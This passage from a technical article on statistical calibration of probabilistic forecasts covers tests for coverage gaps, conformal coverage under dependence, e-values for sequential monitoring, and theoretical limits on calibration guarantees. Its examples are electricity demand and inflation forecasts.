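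In the test on Texas electricity prices, four of the six models produced 80% intervals that covered 74% to 76% of hourly prices. If each of the roughly 880 days counts as one independent observation, the standard error is about 1.3 points. A 5-point shortfall is then hard to explain by chance, but a one-point difference between two models could be due to chance.

### Why a perfect forecaster has a calibration error

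The probabilistic calibration error (PCE) averages absolute coverage gaps, so chance errors can't cancel and estimates of it are too high on average. For a perfect forecaster with n independent forecasts, the gap at level τ is roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of √(τ(1 − τ)/n), and its average absolute value is 0.8 standard deviations. Averaging over the nine levels from 10% to 90% gives an expected PCE of 0.34/√n, which is 0.034 for 100 forecasts and 0.003 for 10,000. A measured PCE of 0.05 is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration in a test of 100 forecasts but strong evidence in a test of 10,000.

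If dependence reduces the effective sample from 100 to 25, the perfect forecaster's expected PCE rises to 0.067. The bias is smaller for forecasters with large errors, because chance seldom changes the sign of a large coverage gap. A forecaster whose coverage is off by 5 points at every level has an expected PCE of about 0.055 with 100 independent forecasts. Small tests therefore understate the difference between good and bad forecasters.

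Splitting the data makes the bias worse. Suppose an analyst tests a perfect forecaster on 50 windows of 24 steps, and all 1,200 outcomes are independent. The pooled error averages 0.010. The horizon-wise error averages 0.048 because each step has only 50 outcomes, so the horizon gap averages 0.038 even though true coverage is the same at every step. The conditioning gap has the same problem, because a curve of coverage fitted against the predicted quantile always fits some of the noise.

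### Testing whether a gap is real

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* compares each measured gap with gaps from artificial data, in which any gap is due to chance.

The study uses a permutation test for the conditioning gap. Suppose there are 40 shops, each with its forecasts and a record of which outcomes fell below which predicted quantiles. The analyst keeps each shop's forecasts fixed and randomly shuffles the complete records among the shops. This breaks any link between the height of a forecast and its coverage, but leaves overall coverage at every step unchanged and preserves the runs within each record. Repeating the shuffle 999 times shows how large the gap tends to be by chance. To get the p-value, the analyst counts the shuffled gaps that are at least as large as the real one, adds one, and divides by 1,000.

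The study tests the horizon gap with a bootstrap. The test draws whole series at random with replacement, which preserves the dependence within each series, and recalculates coverage at each step. It then shifts the results so that every step has the same coverage apart from sampling variation.

The study simulated 40 series with ten windows of 24 steps each. Both tests gave false alarms in 4% to 8% of runs, close to the intended 5%. The bootstrap test detected nearly every forecaster whose distributions were too wide at short horizons and too narrow at long ones. The permutation test checked for distributions that were too narrow for high forecasts and too wide for low ones. It detected them in at least 99% of runs when errors at neighbouring steps had a correlation of 0 or 0.5. When the correlation was 0.9, it detected them in only 48% of runs, because the 24 steps then contained little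 independent information.

The table shows the average conditioning gaps on GIFT-Eval for 686 pairs of a model and a dataset.

| Forecast windows | Measured gap | Expected from chance | Remaining gap | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 0.063 | 0.043 | 0.020 | 37% |
| 50–199 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 47% |
| 200–499 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 76% |
| 500–999 | 0.023 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 68% |
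| 1,000 or more | 0.035 | 0.011 | 0.024 | 79% |

With fewer than 50 windows, chance accounts for about two thirds of the measured gap. The remaining gap doesn't shrink as datasets get larger, as it would if it were noise. Across all dataset sizes, 65% of the conditioning gaps and 82% of the horizon gaps were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The errors hidden by pooled coverage are therefore real, but the uncorrected figures are too large, especially for small datasets.

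Both tests need several series, so a grid operator with a single national demand series can't use either. The bootstrap test also assumes the series are independent. A cold spell that affects every region at once would violate this assumption and could make chance differences look significant.

### The luck of the calibration set

The conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets, and coverage varies from one set to another. The half-width of the interval is the k-th smallest of n past absolute errors. If the errors are independent with the same continuous distribution, coverage given the calibration set is F evaluated at that k-th smallest error, where F is the distribution function of the absolute errors. F turns the absolute errors into independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1, so coverage has the distribution of the k-th smallest of n such numbers. This is exactly the Beta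 distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, and its mean is k/(n + 1).

With 100 calibration errors and a 90% target, k is 91. Across calibration sets, coverage averages 90.1% with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, and about one set in 18 gives coverage below 85%. With the 19 noon errors from the earlier example, the standard deviation is 6.5 points, and 8% of calibration sets give coverage below 80%. With 1,000 errors, the standard deviation falls to 0.9 points.

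If the test also has 100 independent forecasts, variation in the calibration and test sets together gives realised coverage a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, so a result of 85% is only 1.2 standard deviations below 90%. This is the standard deviation to use when checking whether the conformal guarantee has failed. For checking whether these particular intervals have 90% coverage, the calibration set is already fixed, so the 3 points from the test alone apply. A very long test could establish that the intervals have 87% coverage without contradicting the guarantee.

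### Realised coverage when errors are dependent

Zhai and colleagues extend this analysis to dependent errors. In their setting, the m test outcomes directly follow the n calibration errors, and the analyst updates nothing during the test. Their conditions are that the process is stationary, that the effect of any one random shock on later errors fades fast enough, and that the distribution of errors is smooth near the cutoff. Realised coverage is then approximately Gaussian around the target in large samples, with standard error

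σ√(1/n + 1/m).

Here σ² is c(1 − c) times the earlier sum 1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + …. As far as they know, this is the first central limit theorem for the realised coverage of split conformal prediction when the data are dependent over time.

The proof shows why calibration and test data contribute in the same way. Let q be the true 90% quantile of the absolute errors. If 92% of the calibration errors fall below q, the conformal cutoff is too low, near the true 88% quantile. The deviation from 90% coverage is therefore roughly the share of test errors below q minus the share of calibration errors below q. Both shares have sampling error, so a longer test can't make up for a short calibration set.

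To estimate σ, the analyst cuts the calibration period into blocks of ℓ steps and calculates the coverage in each. The estimate of σ² is ℓ times the variance of these block coverages. Suppose 1,000 calibration errors form ten blocks of 100, whose coverages have a standard deviation of 6 points. Then σ is √100 × 0.06 = 0.6. With 1,000 test outcomes, the standard error is 2.7 points, and realised coverage of 85% is 1.9 standard errors too low. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate a standard error of 1.3 points and consider the same result conclusive. Ten blocks give only a rough estimate of σ. To allow for this, Zhai and colleagues also give critical values based on the Student-t distribution, which here raise the threshold from 1.96 to about 2.4 standard errors.

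The method was tested on two simulated processes with changing volatility, using 512 calibration errors and as many test outcomes. The intended false-alarm rate was 5%. The block estimate gave false alarms in 11% and 13% of runs with Gaussian critical values, and in 5% and 6% with Student-t values. Ignoring dependence gave false alarms in 14% and 31% of runs. With half a million outcomes in each set, ignoring dependence still gave rates of 16% and 32%, because more data reduce the true standard error and the one calculated without dependence in the same proportion.

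### Errors with long memory

The theorem doesn't hold if correlations between misses fade so slowly that their sum is infinite, a form of long memory. Zhai and colleagues study Gaussian errors that are weighted sums of past shocks, where the weight of a shock j steps ago falls like j^(−β), with β between ½ and 1. The correlation between errors h steps apart then falls like h^(1−2β). The correlation between misses falls like the square of this, because an interval misses when the error is large in either direction. If β is above ¾, the correlations between misses have a finite sum and the usual Gaussian result holds. If β is below ¾, the uncertainty in realised coverage shrinks only like n^(1−2β), and the distribution of realised coverage is not Gaussian even in very large samples.

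At β = 0.6, halving the uncertainty requires 32 times as much data. In simulations with just over a million calibration errors and as many test outcomes, the middle 95% of realised coverages ranged from 84.3% to 94.0%, so coverage of 85% would not be unusual even with that much data.

For this case, the analyst can estimate how much coverage should vary in the full test by using short blocks within the calibration period. The analyst calibrates on one block, measures coverage on the next, repeats this for every such pair, and rescales the spread of the results using an estimate of β. At β = 0.6, this method gave false alarms in 14% of runs with 4,096 outcomes and in 6% with a million. Two standard methods for dependent data got worse with more data, giving false alarms in 28% and 32% of runs at the smaller size and in 44% at the larger.

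Zhai and colleagues also applied the method to day-ahead forecasts of hourly demand in New England, calibrating on 2024 and testing on 2025. Intervals of 549 MW either side of the forecast covered 91.2% of outcomes. If the hours were independent, coverage would fall between 89.1% and 90.9% with 95% probability, so an analyst who assumed independence would conclude that the intervals were too wide. The block method gives a range of 84.4% to 93.5%, which includes the observed coverage. About 330 independent hours a year, or less than one a day, would give a range of the same width.

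The correction is in the right direction, but its size is uncertain. The blocks are 424 hours long, less than 18 days, and all come from one year. The method also assumes that errors behave the same way all year, which is doubtful for electricity demand. A test with such a wide range is unlikely to reject 90% coverage when the true coverage is 87%, so the failure to reject is weak evidence that the intervals are right.

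### Rare misses

Bank regulators have long had to judge forecasts of extreme quantiles from limited data. Under the Basel rules, a bank forecasts a loss level that its actual losses should exceed on only 1% of days, then counts the exceptions over 250 trading days. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the bank may have to hold more capital. If there are ten or more, supervisors presume that the model is faulty.

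If exceptions are independent, a correct model has an average of 2.5 a year and stays in the green zone 89% of the time. If the true miss rate is 2%, the bank's losses exceed the model's forecast limit twice as often as they should. Such a model still stays in the green zone about 44% of the time and has ten or more exceptions in only 3% of years.

How much such a test can show depends mainly on the number of misses. With 80% power at the 5% level, an analyst needs about 85 independent forecasts to detect a miss rate of 20% instead of 10%. Detecting 2% instead of 1% takes about 980, or almost four years of trading days, and detecting 0.2% instead of 0.1% takes about 9,900. Even if an operator sees no misses in 300 independent forecasts, the true miss rate could be as high as 1%.

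### Testing whether PIT values are uniform

A calibrated forecaster's PIT values are uniform, so a test of their uniformity checks all quantiles together. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between any level and the share of PIT values at or below it. With n independent forecasts, the gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36/√n, or 7.2 percentage points for 360 forecasts.

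The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is poor at detecting intervals of the wrong width. If Gaussian forecasts have a standard deviation that is 20% too small, their 90% intervals cover only 81% of outcomes, and an ordinary coverage test on 360 forecasts would almost certainly detect the error. But the distribution of PIT values differs from uniform by at most 5.4 percentage points, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test reaches its threshold only if sampling variation increases that difference. The test is better at detecting bias. If the forecasts are too low by a fifth of a standard deviation, the largest difference is 8.0 points, although the 90% intervals still cover 89% of outcomes.

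The standard version of the test also assumes that PIT values are independent, so dependence among them can produce a significant result even when they are uniformly distributed.

### Checking again and again

An analyst who monitors forecasts usually tests them more than once, and each test is another chance for a false alarm. A calibrated forecaster tested at the 5% level at ten equally spaced times has about a 19% chance of failing at least once. That chance rises to about 25% with 20 tests and approaches certainty if the testing never stops.

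E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecaster is calibrated, and it works like the return on a bet against the forecaster. Suppose a sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets that 90% intervals really miss 15% of the time. Every miss multiplies the money by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5, and every hit multiplies it by 0.85/0.90 = 0.944. If the true miss rate is 10% at every step, whatever happened before, the expected multiplier is

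0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1,

so the sceptic can't expect a profit. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1/20, however long the betting goes on. The analyst can check after every forecast and reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as the total reaches 20, or at the 1% level when it reaches 100.

In the opening example, 15 misses in 100 forecasts would leave the sceptic with 3.4 units, which is weak evidence. If the intervals really miss 15% of the time, the total should reach 20 after about 245 forecasts.

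Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) construct such bets for PIT values in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*. In one version, the sceptic fits a beta distribution to all past PIT values. Its density can be sloped, hump-shaped or U-shaped, which covers the usual kinds of miscalibration. The multiplier is the fitted density at the next PIT value. Under calibration, the multiplier has an expected value of 1, because the PIT value is uniform and the sceptic chose the density before seeing it.

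The logarithm of this multiplier equals the log-score improvement that Wu and Griffin derive for a recalibration map with the same density. Evidence against a forecaster therefore accumulates as fast as recalibration would have improved the log score. For the narrow demand forecasts in the recalibration example, the improvement was at most 0.06 per forecast. A sceptic who knew the right density from the start would reach 20 units after about 50 forecasts, and one who had to learn it would take longer.

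Arnold and colleagues compared their e-value tests with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in simulations with 360 forecasts. The e-value tests were better at detecting distributions of the wrong width and worse at detecting bias. Overall, the two kinds of test had similar power only if the analyst could stop as soon as the total reached the threshold. If the analyst looked only at the final total, the e-value tests had less power.

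The total can also fall while the forecasts remain bad. Arnold and colleagues tested forecasts for 22 German weather stations, including day-ahead forecasts of wind speed in Schwerin. The total for Schwerin had passed 10 million by the end of 2011 but was close to zero when the data ended in 2014. It fell because the forecasts' bias reversed direction while the sceptic was still betting on the earlier bias. The PIT histogram for the whole period looked nearly flat. Rejecting calibration based on the 2011 peak is still valid, because Ville's inequality applies to the highest total the sceptic reaches.

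Forecasts h steps ahead need a further adjustment because they overlap. The analyst splits them into h interleaved sequences, bets on each separately and averages the highest total each has reached so far. The threshold for this average is higher by a factor of 2.72 × ln h. For monthly forecasts 12 months ahead, this raises the threshold from 20 to 135, and each sequence contains only one forecast a year.

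### Monitoring inflation forecasts

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied these tests to nine models that forecast monthly inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland one to 12 months ahead. They treat an e-value of about 100 as clear evidence against calibration. At the one-month horizon, the test periods contain 470 forecasts for the United States, 175 for the euro area and 305 for Switzerland.

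In several cases, e-values revealed failures that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the full sample did not. One example is a model that summarises many economic series in a few common factors. Its one-month forecasts for the United States showed almost no departure from uniformity over the full sample, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value of 0.97. But the e-value had reached about 10,000 in the 1990s, when the forecasts were too wide. In the early 2000s they were too narrow, and the two errors largely cancelled in the full sample. For the euro area, the same model's e-value stayed near 1 for most of the period, then rose to about 10 million from late 2022, after the surge in inflation, although the full-sample p-value was 0.82.

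Bayesian vector autoregressions, which use several economic series to predict one another, were overconfident in most regions and at most horizons. Evidence against them rose sharply in the United States during the 2008–2009 financial crisis and in the euro area during the 2021–2022 inflation surge. For one-month forecasts, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject calibration in either region.

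Nine models, four horizons and three regions give 108 combinations, so an e-value threshold of 100 allows for about one false alarm. E-values in the millions are far too large to be explained by the number of combinations. Grob and colleagues conclude that simple models were often surprisingly well calibrated, but their results are less favourable at the one-month horizon. In the United States, strong evidence accumulated against the calibration of both a simple autoregressive model and a forecast of no change, mostly in the 1990s.

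The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also rejected calibration in cases where e-values did not. For the no-change forecast in the United States, the test's p-values at longer horizons were between 0.001 and 0.005. Some of these rejections may be spurious, because the test assumes independent PIT values and forecasts several months ahead overlap. But the e-values also lost power at these horizons. In the euro area, splitting the 12-month forecasts into 12 sequences leaves at most about 14 forecasts in each, so Grob and colleagues could detect only severe failures at that horizon, such as those during the inflation surge.

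## What no finite sample can guarantee

More data reduces sampling error, but some guarantees are impossible at any finite sample size. Whether that matters in practice depends on which premise of each impossibility proof a forecaster can give up.

### Coverage for every state of the inputs

An operator would like 90% intervals that contain demand 90% of the time at every temperature, and not only on average. The result that rules this out has three premises:

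- The guarantee holds at a finite sample size.
- It holds for every possible distribution of inputs and outcomes.
- It holds at almost every single value of the inputs, and the inputs are continuous, so no exact value ever recurs.

Vovk (2012) proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that any method meeting all three must produce an infinitely long prediction set at least 90% of the time. The proof builds on a lemma from Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012).

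Suppose an analyst has data from 1,000 independent past days, and consider a temperature band so narrow that only one day in 100,000 falls inside it. Now suppose demand within the band were instead spread evenly over a range 10,000 GW wide, with everything else unchanged. In 99% of samples, none of the 1,000 days falls in the band, so the data look the same as before and the method produces the same intervals. But under the altered distribution, an interval shorter than 100 GW contains demand in the band at most 1% of the time. To reach 90% coverage there, the method must produce intervals at least 100 GW long in about nine samples out of ten. Because the data can almost never be used to tell the two distributions apart, it must do the same under the original distribution, even though demand in the band is ordinary. The same argument works for any length in place of 100 GW, given a narrow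 enough band and a wide enough range.

National demand will never reach 10,000 GW, but knowing a limit on demand helps little. If demand always lies between 0 and 80 GW, the alteration can still move all the probability in the sliver to one value, such as 73 GW. The interval must then contain 73 GW in at least 90% of samples. The same is true of every other value in the range, so the interval's average length must be at least 90% of the range, or 72 GW.

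The argument does not hold for inputs that recur, such as the hour of the day, because an analyst can calibrate on past cases with exactly the same input. But the input to a forecasting network is usually a long stretch of past values, which never recurs exactly.

### What weaker guarantees cost

A compromise is to demand 90% coverage only within regions of the input space that contain at least 10% of days. Issuing 99% intervals achieves this. They miss on 1% of days, so even if every miss falls in the same tenth of days, the miss rate there is only 10%. For Gaussian errors with a constant spread, these intervals are 57% wider than 90% intervals. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) proves that no method can do essentially better if the guarantee must hold for every such region, whatever its shape. For regions with 1% of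 days, the method needs 99.9% intervals, which are twice as wide as 90% intervals under the same Gaussian assumption.

It is much easier to guarantee coverage for groups fixed in advance. The analyst can calibrate separately on winter days and summer days, and each group gets the usual conformal guarantee if its days are exchangeable. Vovk tested the idea on emails, with a target error rate of 5%. With a single calibration set, the error rate averaged 3.6% for legitimate messages and 9.1% for spam. Separate calibration brought both to about 5.1%. Vovk suggests keeping at least 100 cases in a typical group.

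Groups can also overlap. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, start from the fact that coverage is 90% at every input x exactly when

E[f(X) × (1{the interval contains Y} − 0.9)] = 0

for every function f of the inputs. With f = 1 everywhere, this is ordinary average coverage. With f = 1 on winter days and 0 on all others, it is coverage in winter. Their method guarantees the equation for a chosen family of functions instead of all of them. For a list of groups, the simpler version of the method keeps coverage in each group between 90% and

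90% + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × share of days in the group).

With 1,000 independent past days and six groups (the four seasons, plus weekdays and weekends), coverage in winter is between 90% and 92.4%. A randomised version of the method makes winter coverage exactly 90%.

The function f can also be a set of weights. If f gives cold days twice the weight of other days, the guarantee extends to a future period in which cold days are twice as common relative to the others, provided the distribution of demand at a given temperature stays the same. For very rich families of functions, exact coverage is again impossible, but Gibbs and colleagues can still estimate how far coverage will be from its target.

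A forecaster who can't name the groups in advance might ask for coverage within every ball, meaning all input windows within some distance of a given point. Barber and colleagues show that the difficulty depends on the number of values in each window. A network that reads three weeks of hourly demand takes 504 values. With 251 or fewer past windows, a guarantee for every ball above a minimum probability, valid for all exchangeable data, is no easier to achieve than one for regions of any shape. The guarantee for balls becomes useful only when there are many more past windows than values in each window.

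Another option is to assume smoothness, so that demand at 10.1 degrees behaves much like demand at 10.0. Under such conditions, Lei and Wasserman's method approaches correct coverage at every input as data accumulate. Even if the conditions fail, it keeps finite-sample coverage on average and within each cell of a fixed grid of inputs. The data can't confirm smoothness, however, because demand could change abruptly within a range of temperatures so narrow that the sample contains no observations from it.

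For most forecasters, a guarantee for a fixed list of groups is probably the best compromise. It leaves out only the groups nobody thought to list, and the operator usually knows which ones matter.

### Why quantiles are easier than means

Ranks allow some distribution-free statements about quantiles. Suppose an analyst has 100 independent electricity prices from the same continuous distribution. Each has a 90% chance of falling below the true 90% quantile, so the number that do has a binomial distribution, whatever the price distribution is. The quantile therefore lies between the 84th and the 96th smallest price with probability 95.6%.

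No such statement exists for the mean. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved this in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* for any class of distributions that covers every possible mean and contains all mixtures of its members. The premises are much like those for conditional coverage: a finite sample, a guarantee for every distribution in the class, and an interval of finite length.

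A rare, huge outcome shows why. Suppose prices average $30 per megawatt-hour, and an analyst has 1,000 independent observations. In an altered market, prices behave identically except that one hour in 100,000 costs $10 million, which raises the mean to about $130. In 99% of samples from the altered market, no such hour appears. A valid 95% interval must contain $130 in at least 95% of samples from the altered market, and therefore in at least 94% of samples from the ordinary one. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) generalizes the construction by showing that an outcome of size v/τ with probability τ adds v to the mean, however small τ is. If the spike is made rarer and larger, the same argument shows that the interval must contain any given number in at least 95% of samples from the ordinary market.

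The usual interval, the sample mean plus or minus about two standard errors, has the same problem. In 99% of samples from the altered market, it lies close to $30 and misses the true mean. The central limit theorem states that the interval's coverage approaches 95% for each distribution with a finite variance, but the sample size needed to get close to 95% depends on the distribution, and no sample size is enough for all of them.

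The easiest premise to drop is that outcomes are unbounded. If market rules keep prices between $0 and $5,000, Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid 95% confidence interval for the mean that extends $215 either side of the average of 1,000 independent prices. That is very wide for a mean of $30, because it allows for the worst distribution within the limits. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) proves that a better interval, due to Gaffke, is essentially as narrow in large samples as any interval with this guarantee can be.

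For unbounded outcomes, the analyst must assume something about the tails. According to *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022), estimating a mean is provably impossible without a known bound on some moment, such as the variance. Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026) study a weaker assumption in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*. If a is roughly the share of the variance that comes from observations of moderate size, the best possible interval has a length proportional to 1/√(na), so the effective sample size is na instead of n. If moderate prices account for a quarter of the variance, the interval must be twice as long as if they accounted for all of it. The analyst must supply a lower limit for a, because no method can learn a from the data and shorten the interval accordingly.

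They argue that small values of a occur in practice, for example in insurance claims and financial returns. A component that makes up 1.5% of the population can account for most of the variance. A sample of 200 observations includes three from that component on average, but about 5% of such samples include none.

Coverage is an average of hits and misses, scored 1 or 0, so it has a distribution-free confidence interval when the forecasts are independent. The CRPS has no upper limit, so its expected value has no such interval without further assumptions. In a market with price spikes, one model could have a better CRPS than another in every test so far and still have the worse expected score, because of a spike too rare to have occurred yet.

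Quantiles lose much of their advantage in the tails. The largest of 300 independent prices has only a 26% chance of exceeding the true 99.9% quantile. An upper limit on that quantile with 95% confidence requires at least 2,995 prices.

They also lose it when they depend on continuous inputs. The ranks of past prices locate one overall quantile, whereas a network outputs a different quantile for every input. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) proves that locating the median of an outcome given its inputs is as hard as predicting the outcome itself. Even with unlimited data from ordinary days, a distribution-free interval for median demand at a given temperature can't shrink to a point.

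### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of yes-or-no events. For example, a forecaster might announce a range each day for the probability that demand will exceed 65 GW. The forecaster is calibrated if, for every range used often, the event happens at a rate within that range, so demand exceeds 65 GW on 20% to 30% of the days with a 20–30% forecast.

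Randomising is essential because an adversary who could predict each forecast could ruin any forecaster's calibration by making the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50% and preventing it otherwise. The theorem allows the adversary to know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but not the outcome of today's random draw.

Foster's short 1999 proof gives an explicit method. The forecaster divides the probabilities from 0 to 1 into ten equal ranges and, for each range, keeps count of how many more or fewer events have occurred than predicted on the days when the forecast fell in that range.

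1. If the record of some range is currently correct, announce that range.
2. Otherwise, every range has had too many events or too few. The lowest range can't have had too few, since its lower end is 0, and the highest can't have had too many. So somewhere there are two neighbouring ranges of which the lower has had too many events and the upper too few.
3. Choose between these two at random, with probabilities that make the errors balance.

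Suppose the event has happened 6 times too often on days with a forecast of 20–30%, and 3 times too seldom on days with a forecast of 30–40%. The forecaster announces the lower range with probability 1/3 and the upper with probability 2/3. To see the effect, take the sum of the squared errors of all ranges. If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the expected change in that sum is

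2 × [1/3 × 6 × (y − 0.3) + 2/3 × 3 × (0.3 − y)] = 0,

plus a remainder of at most 1. The first part is zero whether or not the event happens, so the adversary gains nothing from either choice. After T days, the expected sum of squares is therefore at most T. It follows that the average distance between the observed frequencies and their ranges, weighted by how often the forecaster used each range, has an expected value of at most √(10/T). That is 10 percentage points after 1,000 days and 1 point after 100,000. Nothing in the method refers to weather, electricity or the calendar.

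Later work showed that other tests share calibration's weakness. Sandroni proved in 2003 that if a test of finite length has at least a 95% chance of passing a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then an ignorant forecaster can also have at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the sequence. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. A forecaster who knew nature's probabilities could announce them and pass with the required chance. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster can do equally well without knowing them, by randomising the forecasts in the right way. Dekel and Feinberg (2006) constructed a test that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing, but it requires a forecast of the entire infinite sequence in advance.

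These theorems assume that the analyst judges one forecaster alone, against a pass mark, and the analyst loses little by dropping that assumption. Proper scores reward knowledge that calibration tests don't measure, so the climatological forecaster scored badly. If demand exceeds 65 GW every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but has an average squared error of 0.25, while a rival who has noticed the pattern has an error of zero.

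Calibration tests can take competing forecasters into account. Strähl and Ziegel describe a test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that an uninformed forecaster can't pass with high probability when an informed one is present. Strähl and Ziegel also simulated Feinberg and Stewart's test, which needs a lot of data, with 25 combinations of forecasts. In the long run, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass that test, whatever the other forecaster does.

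Both replies work only if the comparison includes a good competing forecaster. A proper score shows which of two forecasters did better, but not whether either came near the best possible forecast. If no forecaster in the comparison accounts for the fact that demand alternates, one that always gives a probability of 50% looks as good as any other.

There is no reason to suspect that developers of forecasting networks randomise their outputs to fool analysts. The theorem matters more for methods such as adaptive conformal inference, which correct themselves after each miss. Their long-run coverage comes from these corrections, so it is not evidence that the underlying model captures how the series behaves.

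### One history

Probabilities are easiest to interpret when a situation repeats, but electricity demand in a given country has only one history. An analyst who reports 90% coverage has counted how often the forecast intervals contained the actual demand in that history, and treats the count as if it came from many parallel histories.

This substitution can fail even when nothing changes over time. Suppose a country's market rules never change and make a forecaster's intervals miss either 5% or 15% of the time, and both cases were equally likely before anyone knew the rules. The probability of a miss on any given day was then 10%, and the sequence of misses is exchangeable. Yet as data from this country accumulate, the miss rate will approach 5% or 15%, not 10%. For frequencies over time to match probabilities, the process must also be ergodic, meaning that one long history includes all the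 conditions the probabilities average over. We can't tell from a single history whether a process is ergodic.

Forecasting also requires an assumption about how the future relates to the past. Any model of demand can be altered so that everything changes tomorrow but nothing before then does. Both versions give the past data the same probability, so no test on those data can distinguish them. In the temperature sliver example, a larger sample would eventually have reached the altered region, but here more past data would not help because the versions differ only in the future.

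Some methods avoid the assumption but offer a weaker guarantee. Adaptive conformal inference guarantees that the long-run share of misses approaches the target rate on any single sequence, but it does not guarantee the probability that the next interval will contain the outcome.

To say more about tomorrow, the forecaster must assume that some feature of the process persists. Barber and Pananjady's bound for stationary errors shows how much history such an assumption can require. If hourly errors remain dependent for up to a year, because a mild or harsh winter affects all of them, the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 33 percentage points with three years of data. Thirty years of data reduce this to 3.3 points, but only if electricity demand has behaved the same way throughout, despite the spread of air conditioning, heat pumps and rooftop solar power.
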